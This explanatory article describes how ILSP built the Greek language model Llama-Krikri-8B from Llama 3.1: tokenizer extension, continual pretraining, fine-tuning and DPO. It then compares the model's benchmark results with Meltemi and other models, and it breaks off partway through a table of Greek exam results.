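# Llama-Krikri-8B: the Greek language model from the Institute for Language and Speech Processing

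## What is Llama-Krikri-8B, and how did ILSP present it?

Llama-Krikri-8B is a large language model for Greek. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), part of the Athena Research Center in Greece, released it on 9 February 2025, International Greek Language Day. ILSP made it by taking Llama 3.1 8B, a model the American company Meta had published in July 2024, and training it further, mostly on Greek text. ILSP's launch announcement, *Celebrating International Greek Language Day* (2025), gave the address of a public chat page and links to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download the model.

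A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token, a whole word or a piece of one, is likely to come next. It does this using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The "8B" in Llama-Krikri-8B means that the model has eight billion of them. That is small compared with the big commercial chat systems. The weights take up only about 16 gigabytes, so a single good graphics card can run the model. Krikri is an open-weight model because ILSP lets people download the weights. The term doesn't imply that the training data are public or that the license is unrestricted. Krikri comes under Meta's Llama license, which has its own conditions.

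ILSP published two versions together. Llama-Krikri-8B-Base is a base model, trained only to continue text. Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct is an instruct model, which ILSP made by further training the base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The sample code on the two download pages shows the difference. On the base model's page, ILSP's *Llama-Krikri-8B-Base*, the prompt is an unfinished Greek sentence, "A kri-kri differs from a llama because", for the model to complete. On the other page, ILSP's *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct*, the prompt is a question about how a kri-kri differs from a llama. A base model might answer that question, but it might just as well add a second one, as if continuing a list of quiz questions.

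The example is also a joke about the name. The kri-kri is a wild goat that lives on Crete, and the llama stands for Meta's model. (Meta's license obliges anyone who builds on Llama and distributes the result to put "Llama" first in the new model's name.)

A small team of linguists and computer scientists set up ILSP in 1985 while working on EUROTRA, a European machine-translation project, and it joined Athena in 2003, according to Greek News Agenda's *Meltemi the First Greek Large Language Model*. It is a public research institute of moderate size. ILSP's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 140 people, 57 active projects and €5.3 million in competitive funding. Many of the projects are on unrelated subjects, such as ancient textiles and water quality.

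### Why Greek needed a model of its own

Most large language models learn mainly from English and are weaker in languages that make up little of their training text. Meta has published few details about Llama 3.1's training data. In *Krikri*, ILSP's technical paper on Llama-Krikri-8B, Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) observe that Llama 3.1 struggles to write coherent Greek, and infer that Greek made up only a tiny fraction of that data.

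Greek, with some 15 million speakers, has no larger, closely related language whose models developers can adapt. They can adapt a Spanish model for Portuguese or a Russian one for Bulgarian, said Georgios Paraskevopoulos, one of the researchers behind both of ILSP's Greek models. His colleague Prokopis Prokopidis said the alphabet also makes it harder to transfer knowledge from other languages, Greek News Agenda reports.

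Greek also takes more computation to process. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a vocabulary drawn up mainly for English has whole English words but only fragments of Greek ones. In *Meltemi*, Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues (2024) tested the tokenizer of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, on about two million words in each language. It needed an average of 1.49 tokens per English word and 6.80 per Greek word. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a Greek text takes about four and a half times as much as an English text with the same number of words. The Greek text also uses up the context window faster, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

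### From Meltemi to Llama 3.1

ILSP first tried to address the problem with Meltemi, the first open language model for Greek, which it built on Mistral 7B and released in March 2024. Nasos Katsamanis, ILSP's deputy director, has said the project was prompted by questions from outside. Visiting colleagues from the United States asked what ILSP was doing for Greek, and around the same time someone well known in the field asked on Twitter whether Athena would ever produce a Greek model. ILSP had been collecting Greek text since the 1990s. For computing power it used Amazon's cloud, at $100 an hour, and Paraskevopoulos recalled the anxiety when an error threatened to waste some of that money. Losing three days would have cost more than $7,000, according to Greek News Agenda.

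Meltemi handled Greek and English, had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Athena Research Center, *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!*, 2024). The meltemi is a summer north wind over the Aegean, and the mistral is a wind in southern France, so ILSP had already matched the original model's name with a Greek counterpart before it paired a goat with the llama.

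Less than a year later ILSP had changed foundations. The launch announcement gives no reason for leaving Mistral, but Roussis and colleagues come close to one. In their view the size and abilities of Mistral 7B had set a limit on Meltemi, while Llama 3.1 offered a strong start in multilingual understanding, code and reasoning. Two of their measurements fit that account:

- Llama 3.1's tokenizer needs 2.73 tokens per Greek word. That is still about twice its figure for English, but far below Mistral's 6.80.
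- On ILSP's Greek multiple-choice tests, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on average as Meltemi, before ILSP had trained it on any Greek at all.

The second result can be reconciled with the remark that Llama 3.1 struggles to write coherent Greek, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than writing a decent paragraph. The new project could start roughly where the old one had ended, at least in comprehension. But a better base model could not fix everything, because Roussis and colleagues also attributed Meltemi's limits to a shortage of Greek examples for teaching a model to follow instructions, and to the training techniques available at the time.

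### What the announcement claimed

The announcement is short and contains no test results. Its most concrete claim is that Krikri has a context window of 128k tokens, compared with Meltemi's 8k. ILSP puts this at about 80,000 Greek words, the length of a novel. Meltemi's tokenizer averages 1.52 tokens per Greek word, so its window holds about 5,400 words. The difference matters to anyone who wants to ask the model about a contract or a set of reports.

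The announcement describes the context window as "expanded", which is true only in comparison with Meltemi, since Llama 3.1 already had a 128k window. ILSP's own contribution was to add Greek entries to the tokenizer's vocabulary, which reduced the count to 1.65 tokens per Greek word. With Meta's original tokenizer, the same window would hold about 48,000 Greek words. The window size measures only how much text fits, and a model can still overlook something on page 200.

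ILSP said the model supports Modern Greek and English and can also process Ancient Greek and polytonic text. Polytonic spelling is the traditional system of several accents and breathing marks, which Greece replaced with a single accent for official use in 1982. Older texts, and some later books, may well be polytonic, so this ability would matter to archives and libraries as well as to classicists. The claim has some basis in the model's development, since Roussis and colleagues included Ancient Greek texts in the training data and reserved part of the new vocabulary for them.

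The announcement also claims support for "seven other languages included in Llama 3.1". Besides English, Meta lists French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The claim calls for some caution, because ILSP's training data contained translated texts involving only five of the seven, and ILSP advertises translation between Greek and only those five. Hindi and Thai are missing from both. Any ability Krikri has in those two languages comes from Meta's training, and further training on other languages can weaken such abilities.

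The last claim is that Krikri is notably better than Meltemi at generating both ordinary text and code. Most users would care about this claim most, but the announcement gives no figures to check it against; the benchmark results are on the download pages and in the paper. A day later, Athena Research Center's *Llama-Krikri* (2025), a notice about an article in the newspaper *Kathimerini*, also claimed improved reasoning and more accurate answers, again without figures.

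On the instruct model's download page, ILSP lists more specific uses. These are summarizing and editing, picking out names and judging the sentiment of a text, answering questions from several supplied documents, turning prose into structured data, writing code and calling external software tools. ILSP also claims the model has specialized knowledge of law, finance, medicine and science. The list describes what ILSP designed the model to do, and an eight-billion-parameter model will not do all of these things equally well. Roussis and colleagues are more open about the model's limits than the launch material. They write that Krikri reasons and follows instructions less well than larger and commercial models, and is more likely to make things up.

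### Later versions and replaced weights

Roussis and colleagues posted the paper, *Krikri* (2025), on 19 May 2025, three months after the model came out. It later appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large conference on language processing.

ILSP also released a second instruct model, Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5, with more emphasis on chat. Its download page, ILSP's *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5*, gives no release date. The page cites the May 2025 paper, so its current text dates from that month or later, and it compares the model with Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. The main text of the paper covers only the original instruct model. ILSP presents v1.5 as an alternative to the original rather than a replacement, recommending v1.5 for conversation in Greek and the original for following precise instructions.

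Other variants followed during 2025. In September, *VOX-KRIKRI* (2025) described a speech model that combines Llama-Krikri-8B with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and was trained on about 3,300 hours of recordings. ILSP also lists Krikri Chat and a "Thinking Preview", which it describes as hybrids that can either answer directly or first write out a chain of reasoning in Greek. It calls this a first for the language. Krikri Chat may be another name for Instruct-v1.5, but the v1.5 page doesn't mention a switch between two modes, which suggests otherwise.

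After the launch, ILSP replaced the weights of the original instruct model but kept the name. An early version of the download page doesn't mention the change. On a later version of the *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct* page, ILSP warns users of third-party quantizations that "we have updated the model's weights" and that they may not have the latest version. A quantization is a compressed copy that stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine; the early page already listed five of them. ILSP now asks people to use its official quantizations or to request one. The page for v1.5 has a similar warning that its weights "are getting reuploaded". ILSP doesn't say on either page when it made the change, why, or how much it altered the model's behavior.

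Someone who only wants to use Krikri can solve the problem by downloading it again from ILSP. Test results are harder to sort out, because two groups that both report on "Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct" may have tested different models, and a score from the first weeks after the launch may come from weights that ILSP no longer distributes. Hugging Face gives every upload a revision number, so testers who record it can show which weights they used. Without it, the download date is the next best clue. A small gap between an early score and a late one could come from the change in weights alone.

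## How was Llama 3.1 turned into a Greek model and then into an assistant?

ILSP first built a base model by adding Greek tokens to Llama 3.1's vocabulary, training the model on 110 billion tokens of mostly Greek text, and finishing with a short round of training on selected material. It then trained both instruct models from this base model using much less data, a good part of it generated by other language models.

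### New tokens for Greek

Llama 3.1's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, few of them useful for Greek. It splits Greek inefficiently, averaging 2.73 tokens per word, or about two letters per token. Roussis and colleagues write that it generally splits Greek into single characters, but that must be an exaggeration given this average.

ILSP added 20,992 tokens to Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The team collected sentences from five kinds of text and added tokens for one kind at a time, moving to the next when fertility, the average number of tokens per word, was no longer falling much.

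| Kind of text | Tokens added | Tokens per word, Llama 3.1 | Tokens per word, Krikri |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15,000 | 2.65 | 1.59 |
| Legal | 4,000 | 2.82 | 1.54 |
| Scientific | 1,000 | 2.91 | 1.73 |
| Literature | 500 | 2.90 | 1.89 |
| Ancient Greek | 492 | 3.77 | 2.15 |

Ancient Greek improved the most, even though only 492 tokens were added specifically for it. The figures compare Llama's tokenizer with the finished one, so the 20,500 tokens added for other kinds of text probably helped too.

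Judging by a separate mixed sample, a 1,000-word Greek article used to take about 2,730 tokens and now takes about 1,650, which saves roughly 40% of the computation and fits more Greek words in the context window. English stays at 1.33 tokens per word because ILSP kept all the old tokens. Meltemi's tokenizer is still slightly more efficient for Greek, probably because ILSP had added more tokens to it, about 29,000. For each extra token, the model needs 4,096 parameters to read it and another 4,096 to write it.

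A new token means nothing to the model at first. The model represents every token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and starting the new ones from random numbers would have caused large errors. Training would then have changed the rest of the model to compensate. ILSP instead started each new embedding from the average of the embeddings of the old pieces. If Llama's tokenizer had split a word into three pieces, the new token for that word began as the average of the three. An average ignores the order of the pieces, so this is only a rough start. ILSP then trained the new tokens' parameters on 5 billion tokens of text while keeping everything else in the model fixed. (The settings in the paper don't quite add up: 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each would make 10 billion.)

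### Continual pretraining on 110 billion tokens

ILSP then let all the parameters change and began continual pretraining, the further training of an existing base model on a large new body of text. As in Meta's original training, each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the parameters.

| Part of the corpus | Share of collected text | Collected, billion tokens | Used in training, billion tokens |
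|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 62% | 56.7 | 66.1 |
| English | 23% | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| Parallel texts | 6% | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Math and code | 9% | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Total | 100% | 91.0 | 110.2 |

Many of the Greek sources are official or educational, including the Government Gazette, European Union law, parliamentary proceedings, school books, theses and the open university textbooks of the Kallipos project. Wikipedia and large web collections such as CulturaX supply more varied language, and the Ancient Greek comes from Wikisource, Project Gutenberg, school books and web pages. Roussis and colleagues don't give the size of each source, so it is unclear whether the model was trained on more legal text or more web pages.

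The English part draws on many of the same sources, plus scientific papers. Parallel texts are the same text in two or more languages. According to the paper, they cover Greek, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and some examples put a Greek text next to several translations of it. ILSP's page for the base model describes them only as Greek and English. The math and code include posts from the programming site Stack Overflow.

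ILSP removed documents with several obscenities, very short documents, and any with a "word" of more than 60 characters, which usually means a broken file. It replaced email and IP addresses with placeholders and deleted near-duplicates. It then showed the model some texts more than once, a practice called upsampling, which increased the 91 billion tokens collected to the 110 billion used. ILSP favored legal, scientific and medical texts, encyclopedia-like sources, dialogue and long documents, so that the model would be more likely to memorize them.

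The main danger at this stage is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns from new data. The model uses the same parameters for English and Greek, so an adjustment that improves its Greek can damage its English. To limit this, ILSP made about 40% of the training text something other than plain Greek. Training began with simpler, better-written Greek and a large share of English, a mix closer to what Llama 3.1 had been trained on. ILSP then increased the amount and difficulty of the Greek as training went on. From time to time it also inserted "replay" segments, short stretches of good English or code, to refresh abilities the model might otherwise lose.

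The training ran for about 50 days on 16 Nvidia H200 graphics processors in Amazon's cloud, or roughly 19,000 processor-hours. ILSP used the full context length of 128k tokens, which takes more computation than training on short passages but trains the model on long documents.

### The final round, and what happened to English

The last step for the base model was annealing, a short round of training on especially good text in which the adjustments to the model shrink to zero. ILSP picked 3.5 billion tokens for it from all parts of the corpus. The team scored each document's fluency with a simple statistical model that estimates how likely each word is given the few words before it. They compared documents only within the same dataset, so that legal texts, for example, would not be marked down merely for reading unlike Wikipedia.

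ILSP also added 189 million tokens of synthetic data, which are training examples written by another language model. It gave selected documents to stronger models, which Roussis and colleagues do not name, and had them write questions with reasoning and answers. This set made up only about 5% of the round. To measure its effect, ILSP ran the round once without it and once with it, and tested the model on six Greek and six English benchmarks:

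| Stage | Greek average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| After continual pretraining | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| After annealing on selected text only | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| After annealing with synthetic questions as well | 59.5 | 67.0 |

Continual pretraining brought most of the improvement in Greek, 8.7 of the 10.8 points, but lowered the English average by four points. The precautions therefore did not prevent forgetting, though the loss might have been larger without them. Annealing on selected text recovered 1.2 points of English. With the synthetic questions, the English average was another 3.6 points higher, slightly above Llama 3.1's original average.

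This is good evidence that the synthetic questions made the difference, because the other 3.5 billion tokens were the same in both runs. Repeated runs would strengthen it, since the paper gives only one figure for each stage. It is less clear why such a small set had such a large effect. The model may have picked up knowledge or ways of reasoning from the stronger models. If much of the set was in English, it may have worked as one more replay segment, but the paper doesn't specify which languages it contains. Or the model may have kept most of its English knowledge and needed practice in answering questions, which the benchmarks require, in which case some of the "forgetting" was not a loss of knowledge.

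The finished base model's English gain over Llama 3.1 comes from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. On four of the other five benchmarks, it scores slightly lower than Llama 3.1. Questions written about a supplied document are good practice for reading comprehension, so the third explanation looks plausible. But Roussis and colleagues publish only averages for the intermediate stages, so it is unclear whether Belebele also accounts for the jump during annealing. A run with the same amount of ordinary English text in place of the questions would have helped to test this explanation.

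### Teaching the model to answer

To turn the base model into an assistant, ILSP first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The model still predicts one token at a time, but training penalizes only its errors in the answer, so it learns to answer requests rather than write them.

ILSP did this in two rounds. ILSP gives the exact figures on the page for v1.5, and they match the rounded totals in the paper:

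- The first round had 856,946 pairs, of which 371,379 were Greek and 485,567 English.
- The second had 638,408 pairs, of which 279,948 were Greek and 358,460 English. ILSP chose these more strictly, and some of the answers contain a "thinking" section that works through the problem first.

English made up more than half of the pairs in both rounds, even though the aim was a Greek assistant. Good collections of requests and answers, such as Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, are mostly in English, so ILSP had to produce much of the Greek data itself. It translated some of the English collections with its own translation tool and corrected the results. For some translated requests, it discarded the answer and had another model write a new one directly in Greek. It also had models write questions and whole conversations based on Wikipedia, European law, school books and the Kallipos textbooks.

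Another source of Greek pairs was MAGPIE, a two-step method that needs no existing questions. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fixed template that chat models use for every conversation: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's request, a marker that opens the model's turn, and then the answer.

1. The researchers give a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn and leave out the request. The model continues text, and what usually follows this marker is a request, so it writes one. Because the output is partly random, each repetition gives a different request.
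2. They put this request into the complete template and let the same model answer it.

A system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, can steer the first step. If it describes a chatbot that answers questions in Chinese, the invented requests come out in Chinese. ILSP used the technique to get requests in Greek, steering toward general questions, reasoning and language-processing tasks. One of the models it drew on was Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that performs well in Greek. (Google attaches its own terms to Gemma, which raises a question about the license.)

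The first step works surprisingly well. Chat models are often trained, as Krikri was, by counting only errors in the answers, which doesn't directly teach them to write requests. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models memorize what requests look like anyway, but leave the question open. They collected 4 million requests with answers from Llama 3 in this way. An 8B base model that they fine-tuned only on such data did about as well on some tests as Meta's instruct version, which had learned from 10 million examples. They did not test the method in Greek, where the quality of the data depends on how well the source model writes the language.

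ILSP filtered out low-quality invented pairs using a reward model, which scores each answer for quality, and required higher scores for the MAGPIE pairs in the second round. It chose Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B for its accuracy on RewardBench, an English benchmark. The paper reports no test of how well the model scores Greek answers. The reward model is also built on Gemma 2 27B, so it may favor the kind of answer that Gemma writes.

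### Learning from preferences

In the last stage of training the original instruct model, ILSP used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 92,394 triplets, each with a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Slightly more than half, 47,132, were Greek. The rejected answers gave the model examples of what to avoid, which fine-tuning does not provide.

In the older way of learning from preferences, developers train a reward model on the preferences, then adjust the language model toward answers with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under such a penalty, the best possible model raises an answer's probability more when its reward is higher, so one can calculate the reward from the change in probability. The reward is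 the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, multiplied by a constant β that sets the strength of the penalty, plus another term. That term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when one compares two answers.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model now gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that a fixed copy from the start of DPO gives to it. The change is s(y) = log[π(y)/π₀(y)], and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for one triplet

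loss = −log σ(β × [s(preferred) − s(rejected)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Triplets that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on the training.

This loss has a weakness with long answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so many tiny changes in a long answer add up to a large one, and models trained this way tend to become wordy. Roussis and colleagues used a length-normalized version to counter this. They don't print its formula, and they credit it to Rafailov and colleagues, whose standard loss has no correction for length. The usual form divides each change by the number of tokens n in the answer:

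loss = −log σ(β × [s(preferred)/n(preferred) − s(rejected)/n(rejected)])

Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. Then s is 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the standard loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.60, down from 0.69 at the start, even though the average change per token is the same for both answers. The length-normalized version divides each s by the answer's length, which gives 0.01 for both, so the loss stays at 0.69. The model can reduce this loss only by learning to prefer the better answer for something other than its length.

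Some of the triplets came from existing collections, in the original or in translation. For others, ILSP had a model write several answers to the same request and used the reward model's scores to decide which to prefer. For a third group, ILSP paired a translated answer with one that a model had written directly in Greek. Translated answers tend to carry over English word order and idioms, and Krikri had learned from many of them in the first round of fine-tuning. By preferring the answer written in Greek, ILSP could teach Krikri to avoid this style. However, the more natural-sounding answer may contain a mistake that the translation did not.

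ILSP used safety data in both stages. It wrote some examples by hand and repeated them during fine-tuning to give them more weight. For DPO it added safety preferences, including handmade ones on Greek concerns and sensitivities. It also used existing collections such as WildGuard, which covers harmful requests and refusals. Roussis and colleagues don't say how many safety examples there were or what the Greek sensitivities are, and they have not evaluated the model's risks systematically.

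ILSP reports that DPO made the model's answers significantly better, safer and more helpful than fine-tuning alone. That may well be true, but ILSP published no scores for the model before DPO, so readers can't check the claim as they can for the annealing round. They also can't check the effect of the translated answers, because ILSP published no comparison with a model trained without those triplets.

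### The extra round in v1.5

For v1.5, ILSP lists the same two rounds of fine-tuning and the same 92,394 triplets, followed by a second round of length-normalized DPO on new triplets. The page doesn't give the number of new triplets, but it describes them as "pseudo on-policy". On-policy answers come from the model being trained. ILSP doesn't explain the "pseudo"; most likely the team collected the answers once, from an earlier state of the model, instead of collecting new ones throughout training. It then scored the answers and paired better ones with worse ones.

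This was worth trying because many of the answers in the first round came from other models, and Krikri gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make. Rafailov and colleagues also designed DPO for answers from the starting model, and warn of a mismatch when the answers come from elsewhere. The second round may explain why v1.5 is weaker than the original at following exact instructions. The new scores may have rewarded answers that read well overall, even when they missed a detail such as a required number of words, but ILSP has not published enough about the round to tell.

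## Is it better than Meltemi, and how does it compare with other models?

Krikri is clearly better than Meltemi in Greek, both in ILSP's tests and in those of three outside groups. How it compares with other models depends on the task and on when those models came out.

### The base models

In May 2025, Roussis and colleagues compared the base models on six sets of Greek multiple-choice questions. For five of the sets, they put 5 to 25 solved examples before each question so that a base model would continue the pattern with an answer.

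| Greek test | Meltemi 7B v1.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Krikri 8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 42.2 | 33.4 | 53.8 |
| Belebele (questions about a short passage) | 61.0 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 53.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 40.0 | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite a misconception) | 49.0 | 51.1 | 54.2 |
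| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 41.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 47.9 | 48.7 | 59.5 |

Krikri leads Meltemi by 11.6 points on average. Krikri's starting model, Llama 3.1, was already 0.8 points ahead of Meltemi, so nearly all of the gain came from ILSP's training. The starting model mattered more on some tests than others, as Llama 3.1 was far ahead of Meltemi in reading comprehension and far behind it in medicine.

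Most of these tests come from English. Roussis and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU are machine translations, and TruthfulQA is a machine translation corrected by hand. Human translators produced the Greek Belebele. A bad translation can spoil a question, and even a good one keeps the American background of the original. Only the medical questions were originally written in Greek, and Krikri's gain over Llama was largest on those, at 20.4 points, so translation can't explain the improvement. But ILSP had given medical texts extra weight in training, so the medical result may overstate the gain in other fields.

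### Following instructions and holding a conversation

For the instruct models, ILSP made Greek versions of three English tests. IFEval has 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as answering in more than 400 words or mentioning the word "AI" at least three times. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers. MT-Bench has 80 conversations on subjects from science to role-play. ILSP used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, to give marks out of ten.

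| Instruct model | IFEval, Greek | MT-Bench, Greek | IFEval, English | MT-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | 67.5 | 7.96 | 82.4 | 7.21 |
| Krikri 8B v1.5 | 61.2 | 8.16 | 78.8 | 7.38 |
| Meltemi 7B v1.5 | 32.7 | 6.25 | 41.2 | 5.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 6.46 | 75.1 | 7.25 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 50.4 | 7.68 | 62.2 | 6.92 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 51.3 | 5.98 | 64.5 | 6.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.2 | 8.23 | 75.6 | 8.00 |

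Krikri's score on Greek IFEval is more than twice Meltemi's and slightly above that of Gemma 2 27B, a model three times Krikri's size. The scoring didn't use a judge model, which makes the result easier to trust. However, Krikri was probably trained on similar tasks. ILSP lists a collection called "IFEval Like Data" among the training data for v1.5, and the original model seems to have had the same fine-tuning. Such training is legitimate, but it may make the score a weaker indication of how well Krikri follows other kinds of instructions.

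The newer v1.5 scored 6.3 points lower than the earlier version on Greek IFEval and 0.2 points higher on Greek MT-Bench. A gain that small on 80 conversations could be due to chance, although the English score rose by about as much.

ILSP's third test, Arena-Hard, uses difficult requests that people have sent to chatbots. A judge model compares each answer with that of a baseline model, which by definition scores 50%. In the Greek version, GPT-4o mini was the baseline and GPT-4o was the judge, and scores were corrected for the effect of formatting. Krikri scored 31.8%, compared with 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.8% for Aya Expanse 8B, 27.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and 32.2% for Gemma 2 27B. ILSP gives no Arena-Hard score for Meltemi.

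Judge models tend to give higher scores to models trained on their answers. Roussis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favors GPT-4o mini for this reason, which would make Krikri look worse than it is. The same bias would help Krikri if any of its synthetic training data came from OpenAI's models. For v1.5, ILSP changed the judge to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reports that v1.5 scored higher than GPT-4o mini and the much larger Llama 4 Scout. The large apparent gain over 31.8% may not come from the model alone, because the judge also changed. Separating the two effects would require scoring both versions with the same judge.

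### Did English improve as well?

Roussis and colleagues count the base model's rise from 66.2 to 67.0 in English as an improvement. The six scores they print actually average 66.8, and the conference version repeats both the scores and the 67.0. The discrepancy is trivial. What matters more is that the gain comes from Belebele, as the individual scores show:

| English test | Llama 3.1 8B | Krikri 8B Base | Change |
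|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 74.6 | 72.6 | −2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 82.0 | 80.7 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 66.2 | 65.1 | −1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.5 | 57.8 | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2 | 44.8 | +0.6 |
| Belebele | 71.5 | 79.8 | +8.3 |

Without Belebele, the average falls from 65.1 to 64.2. Oddly, Llama 3.1 scored lower on the English version of Belebele than on the Greek one (72.8), even though the passages and questions are the same and it is much better at English than Greek. Something in the set-up probably lowered its English score, which would fit the earlier suggestion that Krikri's gain comes partly from practice in answering such questions.

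The instruct model shows a similar pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face based on six English tests. Krikri averaged 24.2 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 23.8. Krikri's lead comes from IFEval, where it scored 60.8 against Llama's 49.2. Without IFEval, Krikri's average is 16.9 and Llama's is 18.7. Krikri scored 5.4 points lower than Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 3.8 points lower on competition mathematics.

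On the English Arena-Hard, however, Krikri scored 35.1% and Llama 3.1 8B only 19.7%. ILSP's post-training seems to have made the model a better assistant in English, while its knowledge and mathematics got somewhat worse. These losses are modest for a model meant for Greek, but the averages don't show them.

### Questions written in Greek

The most thorough outside test is *GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, February 2026). In it, more than 80 models answered 16,857 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university, professional and government exams. The researchers tested each model without examples and with five solved ones. Guessing would give about 30%.

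| Instruct model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| Meltemi 7B v1.5 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Krikri 8B | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2 | 91.2 |

Krikri leads Meltemi by 5.5 points without examples and by 7.1 with five. Among the base models, Krikri scores 63.3 without examples, while Meltemi and Llama 3.1 tie at 53.1. The tie supports ILSP's finding that Llama 3.1 had caught up with Meltemi before any Greek training. With five examples, the Krikri base model leads Meltemi by 7.9 points, compared with 10.8 on ILSP's machine-translated MMLU, so the improvement is somewhat smaller on questions written in Greek.

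The Greek training helped most with Greek subjects. On history, traditions and mythology, Krikri Instruct scored 74.7 with no examples in the prompt, ten points more than Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its average lead across all subjects was seven points.

EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages, scores higher than Krikri when given no examples and lower when given five, so neither is clearly better. Some of the test material may also have been in Krikri's training data, which includes school books and official documents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such overlap. They hold back another 4,948 questions for a private leaderboard, but these come from the same kinds of published exams, so they could overlap with the training data too.

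Krikri did relatively well on everyday questions. For *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering*, Mastrokostas, Giarelis and Karacapilidis (2026) built DemosQA, a set of 600 questions from the Greek section of Reddit. Each question comes with four replies, and the one with the most votes counts as correct. Krikri Instruct picked it 56.5% of the time, GPT-4o mini 55.6%, Gemma 2 9B 54.9%, Llama 3.1 8B 51.6% and Meltemi v1.5 47.0%. The top three are too close to rank on 600 questions, and the most popular reply is not necessarily the most accurate.

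The same researchers also used five existing question sets. Krikri beat Meltemi on all of them, by between 9 and 19 points, but where specialized knowledge counted it was far behind GPT-4o mini:

- On civil service exams, Krikri scored 63.7% and GPT-4o mini 75.5%.
- On medical exams, the scores were 45.8% and 67.7%.

The researchers averaged all these scores over three wordings of the prompt, and the wording made a surprising difference. On Greek TruthfulQA, Krikri scored 37.8% with a bare instruction and 54.0% when first told it was a language model for Greek. That difference is larger than its average lead over Meltemi on the test. The researchers also ran the open models in compressed form to fit a small graphics card, which may have reduced the accuracy of all of them.

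### Choosing the right form and writing it

Multiple-choice tests can't show how well a model writes Greek. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, July 2026) tested one part of this, the inflection of nouns, adjectives and verbs, which in Greek involves many endings and stem changes. It used 500 words, few of them common, so that a model would have to apply a rule rather than remember a form. For each word, a model first had to choose the correct form from four candidates and then, in a separate test, write the form or a whole set of forms with no candidates to choose from.

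Krikri Instruct chose correctly for 81.6% of the words but wrote everything correctly for only 30.2%. Meltemi v1.5 scored 76.8% and 13.6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was no better than Krikri at choosing (81.8%) but wrote everything correctly for about twice as many words (63.0%). The original Krikri did better than v1.5, whose scores the paper omits.

Perros and colleagues suggest that the Greek models rely on memorized forms more than on rules. That is plausible, but some of Krikri's failures may be correct answers in the wrong layout, because the test counted only exact matches, accents included, and required one form per line with no labels. The researchers also work for a company whose competing Greek model came first with 84.0%. Their choice of test may favor that model, but this doesn't explain why Krikri is so far behind Qwen.

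### School and university exams

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, September 2026) tested Krikri Instruct on real entrance exams for Greece's selective model and experimental schools and on the national university entrance exams. It did not test Meltemi. All three researchers work at ILSP, and Prokopidis helped develop Krikri, so the test is not independent.

The questions were of three types: closed ones with options to choose from, short ones that need a word or phrase, and open ones that need a full answer. These are the results for the university exams, in percent, without solved examples:

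| Subject | Krikri, closed | Krikri, short | Krikri, open | Llama 3.1 8B, open | Gemma 4 26B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek language | 96.7 | – | 82.0 | 56.6 | 82.0 |
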